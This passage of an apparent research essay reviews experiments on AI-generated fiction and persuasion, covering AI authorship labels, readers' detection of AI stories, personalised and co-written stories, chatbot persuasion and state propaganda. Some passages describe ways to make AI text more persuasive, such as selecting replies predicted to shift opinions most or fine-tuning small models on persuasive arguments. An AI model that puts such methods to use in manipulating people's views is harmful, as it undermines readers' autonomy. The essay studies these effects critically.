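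The students' stories were slightly more absorbing, averaging 4.90 on the 7-point scale compared with 4.65 for ChatGPT's (d = 0.21). Absorption fell by about as much in the earlier experiment when Appel's team shuffled the sections of a story. But readers enjoyed the students' and ChatGPT's stories equally, and found them equally original and thought-provoking.

Differences in pronoun use may help explain the difference in absorption. ChatGPT used more positive emotion words than the students did, but fewer personal pronouns. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8 percent of the students' text and 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's. In a mediation analysis, pronouns accounted for about 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption. Appel and colleagues think pronouns help readers take a character's point of view.

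That explanation is uncertain because the researchers did not vary the pronouns. A story full of "I" may also have more dialogue or a stronger narrator. In the health studies that Green and Appel describe, first-person narration did not significantly increase transportation. The explanation would be easy to test by asking a model to write in the first person. If pronouns are the main reason for the gap, this instruction should remove most of it.

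AI stories did better in a more recent study, *Bot or not*, which Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In the study, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Each reader also saw a label about who wrote the story, which was sometimes false. Readers rated the AI stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Ratings were about 3 percent higher when readers believed a person had written the story.

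If the two effects are additive, a story correctly labelled as AI-written would still be about 3 percent higher in quality than one correctly labelled as human-written. As in the invented example, the AI stories that readers believed to be human-written did best.

These figures are precise for the six stories because so many people read them, but three stories each is a small sample of what people or ChatGPT can write. One weak human story could have produced much of the difference. Appel and colleagues had fewer readers but used 100 stories on each side, so no single story could affect their averages much.

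The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test with a newer model and stronger human competition, including Robin Hobb, whose novels have a large following. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that Lawrence and three other established novelists each wrote a short story on the same subject, ChatGPT 5 wrote four more, and 964 people rated them. The AI wrote the top-rated story, and its stories also had the higher average rating, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

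Lawrence's readers were volunteers and mostly his fans, and they knew that AI had written some of the stories. A novelist's talent may also show less in a very short piece than in a book. Still, these were experienced readers of the genre, and they did not prefer the professionals' stories.

Differences between the models probably explain part of the change from GPT-3.5's slight disadvantage to ChatGPT 5's lead, but the studies also used different human writers, story lengths and questions for readers. Genre may matter too. According to Appel and colleagues, Raffloer and Green (2025) found that readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. In any case, the GPT-3.5 result is now a poor guide to how absorbing AI stories are.

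### What the label does

The purest tests of an AI label change who readers think wrote a story but keep the text the same. *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) used only stories by human authors. In its first experiment, 325 Germans read a story about either a couple's final goodbye or a couple about to miss a flight. Beforehand, some read that the author was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956, and others that it was an AI that used algorithms to build new stories from the structures of existing ones. Those who thought an AI had written the story were less absorbed, averaging 4.35 compared with 4.91 (d = 0.45).

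This effect is about twice as large as the difference between the students' and GPT-3.5's texts. But besides naming a different author, the introduction about AI was longer and described a rather mechanical process, so a plain "written by AI" label might put readers off less.

Messingschlager and Appel suspected that readers doubted that an AI could write convincingly about experiences it had never had. Such doubts should matter less for science fiction, where an AI might even seem to know the subject. Their second experiment, with 489 Americans, tested this with two everyday stories and two about robots. The AI label again lowered absorption in the everyday stories, by 0.45 standard deviations. The drop for science fiction was 0.17 and not statistically significant (p = .060), but the difference between the genres was significant (p = .028).

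The label therefore seems to do less damage in science fiction, though it may still do some. If the explanation is right, Samira's story would be among the worst affected, because it depends on the reader believing that the writer understands fear and loss. A story about an intelligent robot in a camp might be affected much less.

Dislike of AI does not seem to explain the label's effect. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more absorbed in general, but the effect did not depend reliably on their attitude. In the first experiment, it also did not depend on openness to experience or interest in technology.

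Later research has also mostly found that people respond less favorably to writing labeled as AI-generated. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people. The first five tested whether the content of ChatGPT's poems and stories changed how people reacted to the label. A University of Michigan summary, apparently of the same research, reports that people judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had been involved. Chu and Liu also found that the AI label reduced absorption and increased counterarguing, so a label can weaken a story in two ways that matter in theories of narrative persuasion.

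The size of the penalty varies a good deal. The 3 percent at Villanova sounds much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations, but the two can't be compared directly without knowing how widely the ratings were spread. People may also accept AI more readily when they see a reason for using it. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), AI composed stories from thousands of residents' comments on a plan to redraw school zones. Some participants in an experiment criticised the use of AI, but local people broadly accepted it because there was so much feedback to summarise.

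### Whether readers can tell

Most readers apparently don't recognise AI fiction, which makes a label matter more. After the story, Appel and colleagues asked their readers how far they agreed that a computer program had written it. Agreement averaged 4.52 out of 7 for ChatGPT's stories and 4.23 for the students', a difference that could be due to chance. Readers who suspected that an AI had written the story were less absorbed in it. Suspicion may have made them less absorbed, or they may have suspected an AI because the story bored them.

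Sears and Weisberg gave 905 other people two stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was the human's. About 40 percent answered correctly in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. Guessing would give 50 percent on average and, if each experiment had around 450 people, would rarely give less than 45 percent. Readers in the lower-scoring experiment therefore probably noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps taking the more polished story for the human one.

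Knowing about fiction did not help these readers, but experience with AI did. Appel and colleagues similarly found that heavy users of chatbots were more suspicious of ChatGPT's stories than of the students', while light users did not distinguish between them. Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) describes a small test that used articles instead of fiction. Four people who rarely or never used ChatGPT did about as well as chance, while five who used chatbots almost daily misidentified only one text in 300 when their answers were combined. The test shows that some readers can become very good at the task, but nine people are too few to show how many.

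Lawrence's readers, who knew their genre well, judged the origin of three of eight stories correctly, got three wrong and were undecided about two. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind were more successful when they analysed story structure. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that AI stories tend to over-explain their themes and follow tidy, single-strand plots.

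Over-explaining could make a story less persuasive, since Slater and Rouner expect stories to work better when their persuasive purpose is unobtrusive. Ending Samira's story with a paragraph on the dignity of refugees might provoke the resistance that the plot had avoided. Chu and Liu's results show no sign of this, since readers raised fewer objections to the AI's stories. However, those stories were modelled on materials that were already meant to convey a message.

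Readers will therefore usually assume that a person wrote an unlabelled AI story, so the penalty from an AI label will not apply. Readers may get better at detecting AI stories as more people use chatbots daily, but detection could also get harder as models stop producing the patterns that experienced users recognise.

### Enjoyment, absorption and changed attitudes

Most of these studies did not measure whether the story changed anyone's mind. Messingschlager and Appel measured absorption. Appel and colleagues also measured enjoyment and judgments of the text, and the Villanova ratings covered quality and engagement. Lawrence's readers only rated the stories. These outcomes are related but don't always change together. Readers enjoyed GPT-3.5's stories as much as the students' but were less absorbed in them. *Little Mosque on the Prairie* improved its viewers' attitudes to Arabs even though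 it was less absorbing than *Friends*.

Earlier research allows a rough estimate of what a loss of absorption would do to persuasion. Suppose an AI label lowers absorption by 0.45 standard deviations. If the whole correlation of .33 that van Laer and colleagues found between absorption and story-consistent attitudes were causal, the label would weaken persuasion by

$$0.45 \times 0.33 \approx 0.15$$

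standard deviations, or nearly 4 points on the 100-point rating of refugees. With the much weaker link of 0.05 that Oschatz and Marker estimated, the loss would be about 0.02, or half a point. A typical story moves such ratings by about 6 points, so the label could remove most of its effect or hardly any. A label that also provokes objections, as in Chu and Liu's experiments, could do more damage than this.

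The most direct evidence that AI-written stories can persuade comes from Chu and Liu, who found that GPT-4's stories were often as persuasive as human-written ones. This is a modest result, but a model's story that works about as well as one that took a researcher days to write may be enough for someone who wants to influence many people.

Overney and colleagues measured trust, respect and policy positions. They started with 2,480 comments from students, parents and staff in an American school district about their experiences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined three to five related comments at a time into a story with a single first-person narrator. Of the 190 stories, the researchers dropped 66, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged.

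A preregistered experiment compared stories made up mostly of experiences with stories made up mostly of opinions. An experience-heavy story might describe a child's long bus journey to school, while an opinion-heavy one might give the narrator's views on the zoning plan. The experience-heavy stories led to more respect and trust towards people with different views, but did not change participants' positions on diversity in education.

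Both kinds of story came from the same AI-assisted process, so the result does not show whether people would have written better ones. Like the sitcom and the Ugandan videos, the stories changed some responses but not others.

The stories also seemed more trustworthy than they were. Each cited the original comments, but when the researchers checked a sample of 20, they judged the narrator's voice believable 97 percent of the time and the citations correct only 55 percent. Only 12 percent of users interacted with the citations during the four months the stories were on the district's website. Readers can therefore come to trust a fluent first-person account that includes details no resident reported.

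### Whether a label could lose its force

An AI label might act as a discounting cue, making readers less persuaded by a story at first. If they later remember Samira but forget that an AI wrote about her, the story's influence could grow. This inference comes from sleeper effect research on other messages and cues, not from studies of AI stories.

Readers can quickly lose track of who wrote a story. In Messingschlager and Appel's first experiment, 71 of the 423 people recruited could not correctly say who had supposedly written the story, only minutes after reading about the author. Some may never have taken in the information. The researchers excluded all 71, so their estimate applies to people who had noticed the author label. The average effect on ordinary readers may be smaller.

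Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) show people statements from websites with AI-written or human-written content and later test their memory of who said what. The same method could show whether readers of a story forget that an AI wrote it sooner than they forget its events.

However, a labelled story's effect would not necessarily grow as readers forgot the label. It would grow only if the label's penalty shrank by more than the effect of the text itself. In the invented example, suppose readers rate refugees at 50 after an unrelated story, 57 after the AI's story if they think a person wrote it, and 54 if they think an AI did. The label therefore reduces the story's effect from 7 points to 4. Suppose also that a month later the text alone still raises ratings by 5 points, and the label's penalty has shrunk from 3 points to half a point. The labelled story's effect will have risen from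 4 points to 4.5. But if the text alone raises ratings by only 3 points by then, the labelled story's effect will have fallen to 2.5, even though readers have almost forgotten the label. Forgetting the label would also add little if the penalty was small to begin with.

The timing of the label also matters. A label on the cover comes before the story, and Pratkanis and colleagues did not find that persuasion grew over time with that order. Growth is more likely when the disclosure comes afterwards. For example, someone might finish a novel, be moved by it, and then learn that an AI wrote it. She may think less of the book that evening but still remember its scenes a month later.

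## Stories personalised by AI and written together with it

A printed story is the same for every reader, but a language model can tailor a story to one reader, let her choose or write part of it, and change the next scene based on her responses. Any of these could make the story more persuasive or spoil it.

### Fitting the story to the reader

For a reader who teaches chemistry and looks after her father, a model could turn Samira into a chemistry teacher who has to get her father across the border. The resemblance should make it easier to identify with Samira, and it may bring back memories that support the story. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which tailored health messages generally did better than generic ones, especially when they matched the recipient's motivations. But advice fitted to someone's health is also more useful to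 them, whereas making Samira a chemistry teacher gives the reader no better reason to admit refugees.

Readers also know their own lives better than the model does, and a personalised detail that contradicts their experience can break their absorption. A generic story about Samira avoids mistakes about the reader, such as getting their job wrong, because it doesn't include details about them.

Quan and colleagues asked 31 people aged 61 to 82 about a health habit they wanted to start or keep up. GPT-4o mini then wrote first-person stories about someone with a similar goal and obstacle. Participants found these stories more relevant and easier to relate to than two fixed stories about eating habits. This is to be expected, since someone who wanted to walk more was comparing a story about walking with one about food. We can't tell from these ratings whether anyone's attitudes or habits changed.

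A much larger experiment did measure attitudes. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents two descriptions of life in 2050, one after strong climate policies and one without them. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of the parent's own child. The letters from the child used the child's name, age, gender and location.

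Both kinds of letter increased empathy for people living in 2050, but neither made parents more supportive of climate policy or more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters from their own child did no better than the stranger's.

The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both descriptions, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. Of these, 659 had received the report and only 480 the letters from their child, so more parents apparently dropped out of the letters group. Comparing only the parents who remained weakens the randomisation. However, those who remained in the letters group were probably more interested, which should have favoured the letters, so the lack of an effect is still informative. One possible reason for it is that letter readers thought the better future less likely than report readers did.

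### Letting the reader choose or write

People can also persuade themselves. In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a short talk in favour of an assigned position and listen to other students' talks. On two of the three topics, the speakers changed their opinions more than the listeners did. In a follow-up, students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read one aloud. People who come up with their own arguments can pick the reasons they find convincing, and they are unlikely to object to their own words.

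In a 1965 experiment that came closer to fiction, Janis and Leon Mann asked 14 women who smoked to play a patient whose doctor has just found lung cancer, while 12 others listened to a recording of such a scene. Two weeks later, the women who had acted had cut down by about ten cigarettes a day and the listeners by about five. The groups were tiny, but the acting resembles co-writing with an AI, because each woman who acted improvised a story about her own future within a plot somebody else had set.

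AI writing suggestions can shift the opinions of the people who use them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

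Choosing what a character does contributes less to a story than writing it. A reader who has to decide whether a character bribes a guard may feel responsible for what happens next. But the reader also has to stop imagining the scene, compare the options and notice that they are operating software, which could interrupt their absorption. When Peter Vorderer, Silvia Knobloch and Holger Schramm let viewers choose how a television film continued (2001), those with more mental capacity to spare enjoyed having the choice, while the others were better entertained just watching.

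Experimenters can isolate the effect of choice by giving each person in a second group the path that someone in the first group chose, so that both groups follow the same events. Steinemann and colleagues did this with 634 people in *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change* (2017) and found no significant difference in prosocial behaviour, meaning what people did to benefit others. A result from one story isn't conclusive, but it suggests that choice adds little by itself.

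Choice has another drawback for a persuader, because readers may take a path that avoids the message. Samira's story loses its point if the reader can send her to a kinder guard.

### How the As-If Machine works

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan combined personalisation with co-writing in *The As-If Machine*. Their system helps people write about their own lives as if a policy had failed. It has four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The example below follows the intake form and instructions from their experiment on satellite cybersecurity, but the participant Denise and her story are invented.

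Denise lives in a small town in Ohio, pays for nearly everything by card and keeps almost no cash. If the phones failed, she would most want to reach her father to check that he has his heart tablets. The system turns these answers into a profile, which all four agents use.

1. The Initializer writes an opening of at least 100 words. Denise is at the supermarket checkout when the reader rejects her card, and then everyone else's.
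2. The Predictor forecasts what a satellite attack would mean for her. She can't buy petrol, the cash machines are down and her calls to her father keep dropping.
3. The Storyteller combines the opening and these consequences into a plot of about 100 words that covers the next few days.
4. The Autocompleter suggests how to continue her sentences while she writes.

Denise sees the opening at the top of the page, but not the plot, and continues the story for seven minutes. When she pauses mid-sentence, the Autocompleter offers up to about 20 words. She types that she emptied her purse onto the car seat, and the suggestion adds eleven dollars and some quarters. She presses Tab to accept it, then writes that she feels stupid for never carrying cash.

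She has to supply that feeling herself, because the researchers instructed the Autocompleter not to suggest thoughts or feelings. They did this after early testers objected when the software completed "I was" with an emotion the testers didn't have. Participants in the two experiments accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, about one in six. The accepted text was mostly about places, objects and the scenario, while the participants' own text expressed more emotion and used "I" more often.

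Denise has less freedom than this division of labour suggests. The plot instructions rule out any fix or rescue and forbid the agents to let money alone solve the problem. She can ignore all the suggestions, but they will keep steering her story towards a worsening crisis.

### Two experiments with the As-If Machine

The first experiment, in April 2026, was about science funding and had 1,007 American participants. One group used the As-If Machine to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the same system to write a story about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

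The second experiment, in August 2026, had 894 participants in the same three kinds of group. This time the co-writers imagined an attack on satellites, and the expert story came from a NATO workshop. The table shows the co-writers' lead over the other groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
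| Psychological closeness | Unrelated co-writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated co-writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The system made both issues feel closer, even to people with unfavourable views of AI. Some of this effect was almost guaranteed, because one question measured how clearly people could imagine cuts to science funding affecting them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining that.

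The effect on policy attitudes was 0.67 for satellite cybersecurity, nearly three times the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found for films and broadcast stories. On a scale from 0 to 100, co-writers rated the personal importance of satellite cybersecurity at 83 on average, compared with 72 for people who had read the expert story and 69 for those who had written about something else. The effect for science funding was small at best.

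The expert stories were a fairly weak benchmark. People who read the cancer cure story were slightly less supportive of science funding than people who had written an unrelated story. The NATO story did better than unrelated writing, but only by about 0.12 standard deviations.

Denise's story also differs from the expert's NATO story in several ways at once, including its plot, whose life it describes, and whether she reads it or helps write it. The unrelated task keeps the personalisation and co-writing but changes the subject, so it can't show what either contributes. Experimenters could separate their effects by using the same satellite plot throughout and independently varying whether it includes the reader's details and whether she reads it or helps write it.

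Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that attitudes to science funding moved less because people had already made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity, and political ideology predicted attitudes to it better. The system raised support by 0.21 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing among participants who knew little about science funding, but had practically no effect among the rest. The failure of the climate letters fits this explanation, since most Americans have heard a lot about climate change. But the two experiments used different questions and slightly different software, and nobody varied how settled people's views were.

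Participants' comments show some drawbacks of personalisation. Some people said the 14-month wait helped them picture the problem, but others found it absurd. Two people in the satellite experiment complained of invented details about their lives, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

The researchers asked all their questions right after the writing, so the experiments can't show how long the effects last. No follow-up study seems to have appeared since the paper came out in October 2026.

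### Closeness, absorption and changed attitudes

The As-If Machine follows published advice on how to transport readers, but transportation does not seem to explain most of its effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues pooled the two experiments and compared co-writers with readers of the expert stories. Closeness alone accounted for about 0.15 standard deviations of the difference in attitudes, closeness followed by transportation accounted for another 0.05, and transportation alone accounted for almost nothing. Transportation explained similarly little in the analysis by Oschatz and Marker.

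These figures are correlational, because the experimenters did not assign closeness at random. The questions also overlap, since finding an issue relevant to one's life is similar to finding it personally important.

The science funding results give a more specific reason for doubt. Compared with unrelated writing, the estimated effect through closeness was 0.33 standard deviations, more than three times the whole effect on attitudes. The analysis balances the books with a negative effect through everything else:

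$$0.33 - 0.23 = 0.10$$

Co-writing may have reduced people's support in some other way, for example by including a waiting time they found hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that closeness and support are correlated for other reasons, so raising closeness affects support less than the correlation suggests.

The climate letters show the same pattern. Reading the stranger's letters raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support for climate policy. From these figures, we would expect support to rise by about a third of a point, but it did not rise. A story can therefore increase a feeling common among a policy's supporters without winning the policy new supporters.

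### Persuasion by chatbots

In a conversation, an AI can fit each reply to what the person has just written. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. On a 100-point scale, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41 percent) more than a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

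Personalisation added much less. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, education and politics as well. This raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than 1 point. But even a model without this information could read the person's replies and respond to them, so the 0.43 points are the effect of adding the information to a conversation in which the model could already learn about the person.

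Another set of experiments appears to show a larger benefit. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes debates in which 900 people faced either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The data covered gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that without personal data GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was smaller and not significant.

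GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was significant with personal data and not significant without it, but the two advantages may not differ reliably from each other. These results therefore don't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The estimate with personal data is also imprecise, at 81 percent higher odds of increased agreement, with an interval from 26 to 161 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with unpersonalised AI directly and had far more participants, so their estimate is the better guide to what personal data adds.

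These findings may still be a poor guide to fiction. The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. Models told to concentrate on information were 27 percent more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was one of the other strategies, but a chatbot that tells anecdotes during a political discussion is not much like a novel. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, which is too many for a short story.

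A chatbot can also answer an objection as soon as someone raises it. If Samira's story stopped to do so, the reader would notice the attempt to persuade. But people in a debate already know that someone is trying to change their minds, whereas an absorbed reader may be less on guard. Personal details help the model choose arguments in a debate, while in a story they change whose life is at stake. Personalisation could therefore have a larger or smaller effect in fiction than in debate.

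### Role-play with AI characters

Role-play with an AI character combines conversation with fiction. In a novel, any friendship between the reader and Samira is one-sided. An AI version of Samira could remember the reader's name, answer her questions and ask her why she wants the border closed. In Moyer-Gusé's model, trust in a character makes people more willing to listen, so a character who responds might be especially persuasive, but might also start to sound like a campaigner.

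Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes (2025) tested a version of this in *OceanChat*. They gave 900 people scientific information about threats to the ocean, a first-person story by a sea creature such as a beluga whale, or a live conversation with the creature. Because the story and the conversation used the same characters, the experiment shows fairly well what interaction adds. The conversation increased people's intentions to behave sustainably more than the other versions did. It had little effect on support for climate policy or on how distant the problem felt, a result similar to that of the climate letters.

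One short conversation reveals little about people who return to the same character every evening for months. They may come to trust it more than any character in a book. But they choose the character and can often rewrite it, so many will end up with one that already agrees with them. To find out whether the character changes them, researchers would have to assign people to characters with different values and measure their attitudes before and after several weeks of conversation.

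### Steering the reader's responses

A good thriller alternates between tension and relief, and AI stories often get this rhythm wrong. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model continuing a stand-up routine put a punchline in nearly every segment, while the human comedian took time to set up the joke. The researchers trained a small model on human stories to predict how funny or suspenseful the next segment should feel, on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger model then wrote six versions of the segment, a third model rated them, and the system kept the one closest to the prediction. The resulting stories followed the ups and downs of human ones 12 to 35 percent more closely.

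The ratings came from a model that the researchers had checked against ten human readers. Its scores broadly matched theirs, but differences of less than 10 points meant little. The system also does not respond to the individual reader. It follows the course of a typical human story, so a bored reader gets the same next scene as a terrified one.

Other software describes the causes of suspense more explicitly. *Shadow-Loom* (Wilmot, 2026) represents a story as a network of causes and secrets and scores it for mystery, dramatic irony and suspense. Such tools could make AI stories more absorbing. It is less certain that the stories would also be more persuasive, because transportation only weakly predicts attitude change in the better-controlled studies.

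Choosing each scene for its effect on attitudes would be more direct. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar with conversations. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion, then used the reply with the largest predicted effect out of at least 12. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points more so. The same method could select the scenes of Samira's story that would most improve readers' attitudes towards refugees, or most worsen them. It would need many readers to report their attitudes partway through a story, and interrupting them to ask might break their absorption.

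### Personal relevance and moral concern

None of these experiments with AI stories measured whether people thought an act was wrong or a group deserved better treatment. The closest outcome was the greater empathy for people living in 2050, but it did not lead parents to support climate policy or give more. *The As-If Machine* measured support for spending on science and satellites, which people can favour purely for their own benefit.

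A story about the reader's own life could distract from moral questions. In about 13 percent of the critical comments in the science funding experiment, people said they had thought about their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. In the satellite experiment, about 11 percent of the favourable comments came from people who had realised that they ought to keep some cash at home.

According to a University of Michigan page about *The As-If Machine*, the team also hopes to bridge social divides by making other people's experiences feel less distant. Neither experiment tested this. A version about refugees could ask Denise to imagine fleeing Ohio with her father and his tablets. She might finish it wanting her country to admit more families like Samira's, or she might only fill up the car and pack a bag in case she has to flee herself.

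## How AI stories could influence values at scale

People already use chatbots to write a great deal of fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT models from between April 2023 and May 2024. About 34 percent included a request for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play, scripts and "what if" questions about existing characters. Roughly half of these conversations involved fan fiction, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit.

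Two percent of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per person reduced the share of conversations involving fiction from 34 percent to 7.1 percent. The most prolific user began nearly the same scene, set in the world of a video game, thousands of times over several months.

This sample is hard to generalise from. The people in it used free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. They were probably more technical than most chatbot users, and because the chatbots didn't require an account, they may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits on explicit content. There were only about 10,000 users, estimated from internet addresses. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose replies averaged 385 words, so few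 of these people were reading anything like a novel.

Other signs of interest in AI fiction are just as hard to interpret. Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, has more than 20 million monthly users. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection program flagged nearly 20 percent of 14,000 sampled self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-written. But Gupta and colleagues cite economic research showing that many books from the recent surge in self-publishing have few ratings, so people may not be reading them.

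AI-generated stories could influence values in three ways. A government or a charity could commission stories to persuade people. A model's stories could carry values that nobody chose, because the model produces certain plots by default. And people could keep requesting stories that suit the tastes and opinions they already have.

### Plots that nobody chose

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt specified only a length and a nationality. In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful life in the city, returns to her small home town and revives it by organising a community event. In one Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. The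 Norwegian stories often added forest spirits but kept the same plot. The stories played down real conflicts and included almost no romance. Rettberg and Wigers conclude that they favour stability over change and tradition over growth.

Presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that people should move back to their villages. And gpt-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new. But larger, more recent models also have strong habits. Russell and colleagues gave five of them the premises of 10,272 published short stories and compared the results with the originals:

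| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

One of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, also read all the stories and recorded these features. Its answers agreed well with human judgments on a small sample. If readers learn from what happens to characters, reading many such stories might encourage them to think that people can solve their problems by choosing well or by accepting their situation. Samira's story might end with her making peace with life in the camp, and the reader might give little thought to the law that denies her papers. This is speculation, because nobody seems to have tested how default plots affect readers' values.

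The stories also resemble one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) repeatedly compared a short story with two others written to the same prompt to see which was more similar to it. For most of the ten models tested, another story by the same model was closer in 80 to 90 percent of its comparisons. When the original story was by a person, another person's story was closer in only 31 percent. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that 88.3 percent of 20,000 stories by four models contained at least one word from the same list of 11 names, places and occupations.

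The training data do not explain this, since only about 4 percent of the stories used in the later training of one of the four models contained any of the 11 words. One suggestion in the paper is that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave them a narrow range of safe material. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also links the loss of variety to post-training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

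The default plot isn't the same everywhere. According to *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), when popular Chinese models continue a novel, they tend to write about a hero who sets out and conquers his enemy. That plot conveys rather different values from one about a woman who organises a festival.

More detailed prompts can also make AI stories more varied. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), detailed prompts with a biography for each imagined author reduced the average similarity of AI texts from 0.68 to 0.58, and the texts were more varied on average than human ones in the same genre. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that simpler remedies, such as making the model's word choices more random, had little effect. Default plots should therefore matter most for people who type a single line and accept the result. Many users in Gupta and colleagues'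 data wrote much more than a line, since half of their opening requests were longer than 103 words.

### Stories commissioned to persuade

Governments already use AI for propaganda, but mostly to produce news and commentary. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviews campaigns that used AI to run imitation news sites, invent social media users and make videos with synthetic presenters. One Russian operation set up more than 200 websites in 2025. AI made the campaigns faster and larger, but their quality was low and they reached few real people. In 2026, a more careful Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to take part, but its posts also reached few people (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*). DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October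 2026) still treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

In experiments, where everyone has to read the text, AI propaganda can persuade people. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) had some Americans read real propaganda articles and others read articles that GPT-3 had written on the same themes. About 24 percent of people who read neither agreed with the main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked site before and after it adopted AI. The site published more after the change, and its articles remained about as persuasive.

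AI-written arguments do not always persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's personalised arguments changed their attitudes no more than a neutral text did. But training a small, freely available model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive: they changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model's texts did without that training. A propagandist may therefore not need one of the best models.

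None of these campaigns or experiments used short stories or novels. The closest thing to fiction is a series of AI animations with Lego-style figures that a Tehran-based outlet released during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) describes one in which an Iranian man grills four American aircraft over a campfire like a kebab. *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, a government unit that monitors foreign disinformation, links the outlet to the Iranian state and estimates that at least 83 million people saw the videos in March 2026. The report uses "users" and "views" interchangeably, so the number of people may be lower.

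The outlet's earlier videos, in Farsi with human presenters, had attracted little attention. It switched to English and to cartoons at the same time, a week into a widely followed war, so the cartoon format may explain only part of the increase in attention. There is also no evidence on whether the cartoons changed anyone's attitude to Iran, and many viewers may just have found them funny.

### Stories people request for themselves

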